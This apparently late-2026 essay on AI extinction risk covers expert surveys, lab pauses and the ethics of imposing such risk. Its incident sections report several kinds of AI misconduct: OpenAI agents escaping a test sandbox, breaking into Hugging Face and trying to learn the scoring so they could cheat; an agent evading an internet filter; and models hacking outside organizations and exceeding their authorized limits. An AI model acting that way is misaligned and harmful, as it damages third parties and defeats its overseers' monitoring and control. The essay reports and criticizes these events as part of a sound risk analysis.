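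Experts tend to agree about who should act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

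### People inside the companies

We can't learn much from surveys of conference authors about the few thousand people who build the most powerful models, but some of these people have spoken more directly. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarized them in Czech.

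Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, without giving a date. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years. Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so his figure applies only to that scenario. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

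These statements support the premise that some builders know the danger, and they make Coxon's account of private fears more believable, but they can't show how common such fears are. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, largely agrees with Coxon, and admits that safety teams are overrepresented. People who join a safety team were probably already more worried than their colleagues, and a pretraining engineer who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it.

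Employment could bias the answers in either direction. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. She might have a reason to play down the danger to protect the company, or to exaggerate it to make her work sound important.

Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He is probably sincere, but it is hard to check whether his work has that effect. If he finds a way to detect deception in models, that makes a model safer, but it may also make his employer more confident about building a stronger one. Neither he nor anyone else can tell from his good intentions which effect is larger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee among the first twelve, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

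### The promise Anthropic dropped

What companies do is better evidence than what their employees feel, and the most informative cases are those in which caution costs them something.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In it, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

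Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, and Anthropic finds that it doesn't know how to keep its next model under control. It would have stopped under the old promise, but it can carry on under the new policy. The leading companies are often close, so the exception could easily apply in most of the cases that matter.

Anthropic's reason is the replaceability argument, which has some merit, and the company changed its policy publicly instead of quietly breaking it. But outsiders had cited the promise as a reason to trust Anthropic more than its rivals. A promise provides little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

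Even so, Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model in the following months, and at the end of August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps were smaller than a general pause, and Anthropic itself decided when to start and end them.

Voluntary restraint might also delay the laws that would make restraint compulsory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters saw the decision on Mythos as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in soon. Others thought governments would do less because companies were already holding back.

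### How OpenAI found out about Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

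The researchers running the test did not know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

That is a week after the attack ended. Hundreds of agents were exchanging tens of thousands of messages, and nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to notice. Since July, a defender of the company can no longer say that its people are bound to spot anything really alarming.

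Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One of the models released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, which are supposed to be among the safer ways to find out what a model can do.

These are only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. Hugging Face had a strong interest in finding out who had broken into its systems. If an agent copied some files from a company with weaker security, or did something odd inside the developer's own network, there might be no victim to complain. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and a company with poor monitoring could have a better public record than one that searches carefully for incidents.

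The same difficulty applies to explanations of incidents, such as the one Anthropic gave Congress and later walked back. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, which gave outsiders more evidence than the company's own word. But this kind of investigation requires the company's invitation, and OpenAI could have chosen not to give one.

### The pauses

What OpenAI did next is the best evidence on its side:

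- On 18 August it announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier it had named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber danger in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.
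- On 20 September an agent in a training run slipped past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also said that it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, including training and testing, until it was confident in additional safeguards.
- On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do, as Reuters relayed.

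It is hard to dismiss all of this as public relations. OpenAI gave up weeks of training in the middle of a race and then gave up a product. A company that cared only about winning would have found an excuse to continue. No law required this, so people at OpenAI evidently have the will and the authority to halt expensive work when they are frightened enough.

A less generous observer would point out that the August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the September pause came after another agent got out. Any changes OpenAI made in August had not prevented that second escape. Between the two pauses, OpenAI had also restarted its largest training run and released a model that it rated as its most dangerous yet for hacking.

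News agencies disagree about how quickly OpenAI reacted in September. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, said the escape on 20 September triggered the pause, which would mean OpenAI responded within days. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI waited weeks or months before stopping the kind of work that had caused the trouble.

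The general problem was familiar. Insider.gr notes that models had been showing a tendency to scheme for much of the previous two years, while most of the attention went to the technology's economic prospects. The company might answer that nobody could have foreseen what happened. That is partly true of the details, since it would have been hard to predict that 1,200 agents would set up their own message board.

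The record shows that developers respond seriously to accidents but prepare for them badly. In most industries, this would be a normal stage before improvement. Early aeroplanes crashed, engineers studied the wreckage, and flying became very safe. But learning from accidents is much less useful if one could kill everyone.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks better, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted before release, as a safety process should. But withholding a model from customers doesn't make it safe for its developer to run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, and the one that escaped in September was still in training. Cancelling a launch would not have prevented either incident. Nor would it prevent the outcome Hubinger fears most, in which AI improves itself inside a company.

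OpenAI's critics can also use its pauses against it. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much slowing down depends on coordination, and that they could stop on their own. In September OpenAI did stop some of its most important work without waiting for Anthropic, Google or China to do the same. Stopping for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up on AGI, so this doesn't prove that a company could stop for years. But it does make it harder for OpenAI to say that its rivals leave it no choice.

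## When it is wrong to take such a risk on others' behalf

A company that could stop but carries on needs a good reason. How good the reason must be depends partly on the size of the danger, which nobody knows. But people often deal with uncertain dangers, and we have fairly settled ideas about when they deserve blame.

### Recklessness, negligence and honest error

A driver who knows her brakes are bad is reckless, and one who never bothered to check them is negligent. But a driver whose mechanic checked them last week and missed a crack has made an honest error, and most people wouldn't blame her. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on how much risk AI agents should take for their users, also uses the example of bad brakes, and argues that AI developers have a duty to test their systems extensively before deployment to avoid negligence.

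Suppose a developer is about to launch an AGI and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will kill everyone. She is reckless unless she has an extraordinary reason, such as strong evidence that humanity's chances would be even worse if she stopped. She is reckless even if the real danger turns out to be tiny, because she was willing to take what she believed was a 50% risk of killing everyone.

A researcher who puts the risk at 10% needs nearly as good an excuse as she would at 50%. She may feel that her position is quite different, since things will probably be fine, but a driver who thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody on the way to work ought to stay at home.

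If a researcher thinks the risk is 1%, a lot depends on how she arrived at that number. If she tested the system thoroughly, paid outsiders to look for faults and took her critics seriously, but the true risk was 30%, she made an honest error and has to justify only the 1% she knew about. If she chose 1% because it sounded reasonable, or because a higher number would have been awkward, she was negligent.

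By these standards, the developers who take the danger most seriously face the worst accusation, as Anthropic did from Coxon. But if we blame people more for admitting to a danger, we give them a reason not to look for one. So when the stakes are this high, we should also blame people heavily for not looking. After the break-ins of 2026, no frontier developer can say it never considered that it might lose control of an AI.

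People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, though it doesn't call for a ban. Pei Wang put the burden on those who wanted to slow research down. Normally the burden falls on whoever imposes the risk. A drug company, for example, has to show that its drug is reasonably safe before selling it. Wang could answer that we don't ask this of basic research. That was a fair description of his own work in 2012, but not of what the largest AI companies do now.

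### Is there an acceptable number?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company should be even more careful than the driver, because he is risking the lives of eight billion people without knowing the odds or asking them.

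The example shows that a 1% risk is far too high for a trivial benefit. It is less clear whether that risk is too high when the benefit might be a cure for cancer.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk either. He wouldn't object to a probability of $10^{-30}$, which is far smaller than the risk of crossing a street. A probability of one in a million is a harder case. It would mean 8,000 expected deaths, but he is wary of relying on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as Pascal's wager does.

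Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström does not give his own number but thinks current risks are well above it.

He also warns against spending the 2% again on every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

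$$0.98^{35} \approx 49\%$$

To keep the total risk from all 35 releases below 2%, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. The releases wouldn't be fully independent, since a harmless model is some evidence that similar ones are harmless. But a company that judges each model separately can still take a far larger total risk than anyone there would have approved at the start.

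The one real precedent for risking everything is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some of the Manhattan Project's physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by recommending further work. The project went ahead anyway. The physicists had at least tried to find out, so they were not negligent. Whether the test was reckless depends on how much doubt remained, and on whether there was still good enough reason to hurry two months after Germany had surrendered.

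### Consent

Häggström explains why medical consent is a poor model for projects that affect the whole world, such as building AGI. A surgeon who operates on a patient without permission wrongs him even if the operation goes well. But if every person had a veto over large projects, a single objector could stop any of them, and technological progress would stop. If people have no veto, then, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, it is misleading to speak of informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

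We also impose small risks on each other constantly without asking. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and we think this is reasonable as long as the driver is careful. We usually justify it on the grounds that the risk is tiny and nearly everyone, including most pedestrians, benefits from cars. A 1% chance of extinction isn't tiny. The benefits of AGI might reach everyone, but a farmer in Malawi has no guarantee of receiving a medicine discovered by an American company's AI, whereas extinction would certainly include her.

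Häggström therefore wants collective consent. In his 2025 paper he asks for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and the voters are well informed about it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the minimum at agreement from a "solid majority of the world's population".

No institution could hold such a vote at present, so insisting on one might mean waiting forever. A majority also can't consent for the minority. If 60% of people voted to accept a 10% chance of extinction, the other 40% would face the same danger against their will. Some people would also object to waiting, and nobody has asked for their consent to it. Someone with a terminal illness, for example, might gladly accept a large risk for the chance of a cure.

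Her case is not quite parallel, because her illness, not the people who hold back, would kill her. But it shows that refusing to build AGI can't be everybody's preferred choice.

The lack of consent is a stronger objection to companies deciding to take this risk than to anyone ever deciding to take it. Governments start wars and license nuclear power stations without unanimous agreement, but voters can remove many governments, while hardly anyone at risk from AGI can remove a company's chief executive. A developer who accepts binding limits from governments, and doesn't lobby to weaken them, has a better answer to this objection than one who decides alone.

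### The cost of waiting

Goertzel made his remark about killing his grandma in reply to the commenter who had compared him to someone committing the Holocaust. He proposed a slogan, "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!", but then reconsidered. His serious point, in the IEET text, was that many people die every day and that advanced AGI could help cure them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same point without joking in 2023, when he wrote that deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

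Failing to develop a cure is not murder. If it were, every biologist who left research to work in a bank would be a murderer. But the deaths a cure could have prevented still matter, and one can compare them with the danger of developing AGI.

About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.3 billion. Assume, very generously, that AGI would prevent every death. Delaying it by a year would then cost 62 million lives. The delay would also save lives if developers used the extra time to make extinction less likely. The gain and the loss are equal when

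$$\text{reduction in extinction risk} = \frac{62 \text{ million}}{8.3 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.75 \text{ percentage points}$$

For example, if a year's safety work cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting saves 83 million expected lives and loses 62 million, so it is worth it. If the work only cuts the risk to 9.5%, waiting saves about 42 million, so it isn't worth it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Counting future generations requires an estimate of how many people there might be, and Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of $10^{16}$ future people on Earth.

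| Assumption | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents every death | 0.75 percentage points |
| AGI prevents one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| AGI prevents every death, and each future person counts a thousandth as much as a living one | 0.0006 points |
| AGI prevents every death, and future people count fully | 0.0000006 points |

AGI might prevent few deaths, either because wars and accidents would continue or because poor countries couldn't afford the new treatments. Slow drug trials make less difference than one might expect, because even if cures arrive ten years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year still delays them by a year.

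If future people count fully, a one-in-160-million reduction in the risk justifies the delay. Even people who give future generations very little weight should want to wait for almost any improvement in safety. But they also have to consider other dangers that AGI might prevent. Goertzel suspected in 2010 that advanced AGI was our best hope of surviving the century. If the world faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from engineered plagues or nuclear war, and AGI would remove it, a year's delay has to make AGI safer by more than 0.1 percentage points to reduce the overall risk of extinction.

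### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom, who had done a lot to draw attention to AI's dangers, published a much longer version of this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Some people ask whether it would be "wildly irresponsible" to expose our species to a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation, and he answers that it might not be. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others have made, and prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

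His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Launching with a probability $x$ of immediate universal death then increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 97\%$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

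But nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a certain fraction each year. These are some of the results of his basic model:

| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
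| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if research progresses very slowly, and it doesn't have to last long if progress is fast.

The results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year. That is reasonable over a lifetime but far too high for the next few years, because the world's population is young. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population.

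The difference can change what his model recommends. His formula for the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting risk, $r$ is the rate at which it falls, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI. If the quantity in brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Take a starting risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, so that $r \approx 0.105$. With Bostrom's death rate, the quantity is 0.54 and the model recommends launching at once. With the actual rate it is 1.66, and the model recommends waiting nearly five years. (The best wait is slightly shorter in practice, because the people alive today will grow older and die at a higher rate.)

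Bostrom also considers people who care more about the next years of their lives than about years in the distant future, and finds that they should usually wait somewhat longer. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He worries that an earlier pause might make people less willing to pause when it matters, shift the work to less scrupulous developers, or become a permanent ban.

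In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though he says he doesn't endorse this as a complete moral view. One reader of a forum copy objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The reader also asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but by Bostrom's measure it does no harm. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

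Häggström finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent. When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that one can work out what would be good for a patient without settling who should make the decision. That is a fair defence of the research, but it leaves his surgical comparison incomplete, because a surgeon who is convinced that an operation would help still has to ask the patient.

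His results also suggest that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally want AGI sooner. The people who launch it may gain money and glory that nobody else will get. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. If so, a developer's willingness to share the danger with everyone else is not very reassuring.

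### If somebody else would do it

A shopkeeper who sells poison to a man he knows is planning a murder can't excuse himself by saying that the shop next door sells it too. Refusing might not have saved the victim, but the shopkeeper still knowingly helped to kill him.

AGI developers usually claim more than this. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) cites a 2024 work by Goertzel and Montes for the view that well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much, because their systems could counterbalance those of less well-meaning companies and governments. If that is true, well-meaning developers resemble a shopkeeper who keeps the man from going next door by selling him something harmless.

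To see what this argument needs, suppose a careful developer's AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's has a 20% chance. If she stops, the rival launches with probability $q$. If she goes ahead, the rival doesn't launch at all. She makes the world safer only if

$$10\% < q \times 20\%, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 50\%$$

So it isn't enough that somebody else *might* build it. And if her launch doesn't stop the rival, she makes things worse. With both systems running and independent risks, the chance of catastrophe is

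$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.8) = 28\%$$

which is higher than if she had left the rival to it. Her AGI would have to make the rival's safer, or defend people against it, for her to do any good.

If her progress also makes the rival hurry, its 20% might become 30%. She cannot use any of these sums to excuse herself if both developers would stop under an agreement.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a version of this problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that in 1939 he realized that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and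 underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Rotblat gave up the replaceability argument when he stopped believing its premises. A developer who cites a dangerous rival has the same duty to keep checking whether the rival is as close, as determined and as careless as she thinks. She has an obvious motive to exaggerate, because a rival that looks more dangerous gives her a better excuse to do what she already wants to do.

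### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were careful and unselfish, there would be a problem with letting each decide alone. Suppose that 20 groups could launch an AGI that is in fact unsafe, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them launches is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Each group gets the answer right 95% of the time, yet disaster is more likely than not, because any group can act without the others' agreement. The most optimistic group therefore decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

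The 64% figure assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. AGI developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be only 5%, though they would then all go wrong together. There may also be fewer than 20 serious competitors, and with five the figure is 23%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way to do this is to imagine that everyone else has considered the same decision and said no, and then ask whether going ahead still seems wise. This is good advice for a self-described stubborn maverick like Goertzel. If many capable people have decided that something is too dangerous, the one who disagrees is more likely to be wrong than if he were the only one judging. He also can't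 argue that somebody else would do it, because the others have refused.

The groups could also hold a vote and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues object that if only those capable of acting can vote, the vote excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A poll of the leading AI companies, for example, would leave out everyone who refused to join one. Including everyone the decision affects would avoid this problem, but would require something like the democratic consent that Häggström wants.

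Scientists have managed a pause of this kind at least once. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for continuing the research. But they had less money at stake than AGI developers, who could lose a company worth a trillion dollars by pausing.

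Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent thinkers that they benefited from a little extra recklessness. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up the objection and defends acting alone.

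The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but it only weakly supports launching an AGI that other experts consider deadly. Mavericks can benefit a society on balance only if none of them destroys it.

The same problem can also prevent a pause. If all 20 groups have to agree to one, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will refuse and the agreement will fail. This is a reason to rely on laws that bind holdouts rather than on promises that depend on everyone's good judgment.

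## How warnings of extinction affect relations with AGI researchers

An agreement to slow AI down is much easier to reach with the help of the people who build it. Warnings of extinction might win these people over, or might convince them that those giving the warnings are cranks who want to put them out of work.

### Goertzel and his commenters

In 2010, some readers replied to a blog post about OpenCog by telling Goertzel they hoped the project would fail, and others wrote to him privately. In the text republished at IEET, he was fairly careful about whom he blamed. He thought the commenter who brought up the Holocaust probably had no direct connection with the Singularity Institute. He supported most of what the Institute did. He had enjoyed all of its Singularity Summits, a series of public conferences, and praised it for inviting speakers who disagreed with it.

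So he blamed the Institute's supporters, rather than its leaders, for the abuse. But he attributed the Scary Idea to some of the Institute's researchers as well, and the idea would have bothered him even if everyone had been polite. He didn't mind radical ideas, since his own approach to AGI was radical and most of his friends in the field were less excited about it than he was. But he wrote that his ideas were not "telling whole research fields that if they succeed they're bound to kill everybody".

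Politeness can't entirely solve this problem. An advocate who compares a researcher to a mass murderer will alienate him for no benefit. But someone who believes the Scary Idea will hope that OpenCog fails whether or not they say so, and Goertzel could work that out.

### Losing the AGI community

Muehlhauser's 2012 dialogue with Pei Wang was civil, but it worried some of the Institute's supporters on LessWrong. One reader with no background in AI found Wang far more convincing, because Wang wrote plainly while Muehlhauser used phrases like "convergent instrumental goals". Others thought Wang's simplicity was misleading. His comparison between AGIs and children is easy to follow because we already understand children, but an AGI might be nothing like a child.

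Muehlhauser kept linking to articles that he said explained why Wang was wrong, and he wished Wang had read them. A reader told him that you can't expect a busy person to follow all five links in an email unless he already takes you very seriously.

Both sides were condescending. One reader felt that Wang had treated Muehlhauser like an undergraduate asking about sorting algorithms. Another joked that Wang thought the undergraduate naive for not realizing that all sorting algorithms are really bubble sort, one of the crudest.

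Wang had written that most AGI researchers did not accept Friendly AI and had not bothered to criticize it. This dismayed one supporter, who concluded that the Institute would have to communicate better to win the AGI community's support. Someone suggested approaching students instead, since they would lose less by deciding that AI research is dangerous. Another reader pointed out that the Institute wanted to slow down the work Wang cared about, so he would naturally consider its contribution destructive. And one told the supporters to consider the simpler explanation that the Institute's argument was bad.

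Clearer writing would have reduced the jargon but not the conflict of interests, and it might have made a bad argument easier to reject. The supporters had little evidence about which problem mattered most. One had asked a cognitive scientist and another researcher for their opinion, and heard that Bostrom was a "sloppy thinker" and the Institute's understanding of AGI was naive. Another supporter had warned a neuroscientist about the dangers of copying human minds into computers, and the neuroscientist thought for a while, agreed, and wrote a paper with him.

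### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell, kept receiving requests to assess the Singularity Institute. In 2012, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. He wrote that the Institute's case for its work seemed "both wrong and poorly argued". Supporters had dismissed objections like his as "layman's misunderstandings", and for a long time he had thought they might be right. He changed his mind after many discussions with people on both sides.

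Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had designed an AGI and had a seemingly airtight argument that it was Friendly, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked. He thought that switching it on would still lead to disaster more than 90% of the time. Complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and by the Institute's own reasoning a small mistake would be fatal.

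He preferred to build a "tool", such as Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The user can reject the route, and the software has no reason to trick her into accepting it. He complained that the Institute had published almost nothing about whether AGI could work like this.

Karnofsky considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and he later helped found Open Philanthropy, which became one of the main funders of AI safety research. The supporters who called him confused were alienating someone who would be very useful to their cause.

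Muehlhauser responded to Karnofsky much better. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's criticism, he said he generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the Institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this reply significantly in the Institute's favour.

### From Puerto Rico to the extinction statement

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit, brought AI researchers together with people who worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter published around the same time called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" but did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed, including DeepMind's founders and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Researchers could sign it whether they feared a hostile superintelligence or wanted self-driving cars to brake reliably.

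The agreement was so shallow that people were soon arguing about what researchers believed. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, and 92.5% of the 80 who answered said either more than 25 years away or never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had not asked whether it would be dangerous. They were right, since a person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be very worried about it.

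In May 2023, thirteen years after Goertzel's post, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the heads of three leading AGI companies, signed it.

They did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

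Company leaders will say that AI might kill everyone, so the word "extinction" doesn't seem to be what puts them off. They are much less willing to say that they should stop building AI because of that risk.

### What 28 researchers thought of the arguments

Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out which texts about AI risk appeal to ordinary machine-learning researchers. They picked people at random from among those who had published at three major conferences in 2021, paid them to go through a set of introductory materials, and asked them to rate each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rated how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, combined the three ratings into a rough order:

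| Author | Kind of material | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Blog series by a machine-learning researcher | Most preferred |
| Vael Gates | Talk about interviews with AI researchers | Joint second |
| Sam Bowman | Essay by a machine-learning researcher | Joint second |
| John Schulman | Piece by a co-founder of OpenAI | Joint fourth |
| Stuart Russell | Piece by a computer scientist | Joint fourth |
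| Ajeya Cotra | Essay on why alignment could be hard | Disliked |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Report on power-seeking AI | Most disliked |

The researchers liked Carlsmith's report least, and it comes closest to the argument Goertzel had asked for. In their written comments, they often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence. They disliked philosophy, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns noted that they and people in effective altruism like Cotra's and Carlsmith's work. They concluded that the field needed more technical introductions by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues.

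This was a tiny pilot study. Most of the texts had 28 ratings and a few had 29 or 30, according to a reply to a reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. Gates's own talk was on the list, and the people rating it knew who was running the survey and had not yet been paid. Gates thought this made little difference, because they were happy to criticize everything, including the talk.

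A bigger weakness is that readers can like a text without being persuaded by it, so an excellent article about something else could win this contest. Steinhardt's popular series is mainly about how AI systems can change in surprising ways as they grow, and contains little about alignment or extinction. One LessWrong reader suspected that most researchers would read it and carry on as before, whereas people who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophe.

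The authors' status may also have affected the ratings, since a claim that seems insightful from a famous colleague can seem speculative from a stranger. A reader proposed testing this by showing people the same texts with the names swapped, which would have been a good experiment. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted that they had the money or access to researchers to run it.

Some readers concluded that people should begin with uncontroversial claims and let researchers reach the frightening ones themselves. This alarmed another reader, who wanted people to choose arguments because they were true, since the same technique would work just as well for a false conclusion. One supporter of the approach replied that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and would be happy for sceptics to approach him in the same way. Mathematics teachers also start with the easy steps,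 and his argument is the stronger one, provided that the writer doesn't hide the intended conclusion.

Researchers' unfamiliarity with the arguments seems to have lasted. In a later survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that sounded like jargon in Muehlhauser's dialogue. The least worried tended to know the least about such concepts, perhaps because learning about them makes people worry or because people who already worry read about them.

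### Soares's case for bluntness

A few months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, Nate Soares told people who fear AI that they were being too cowardly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and that they are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker presents it as obvious and serious.

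He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

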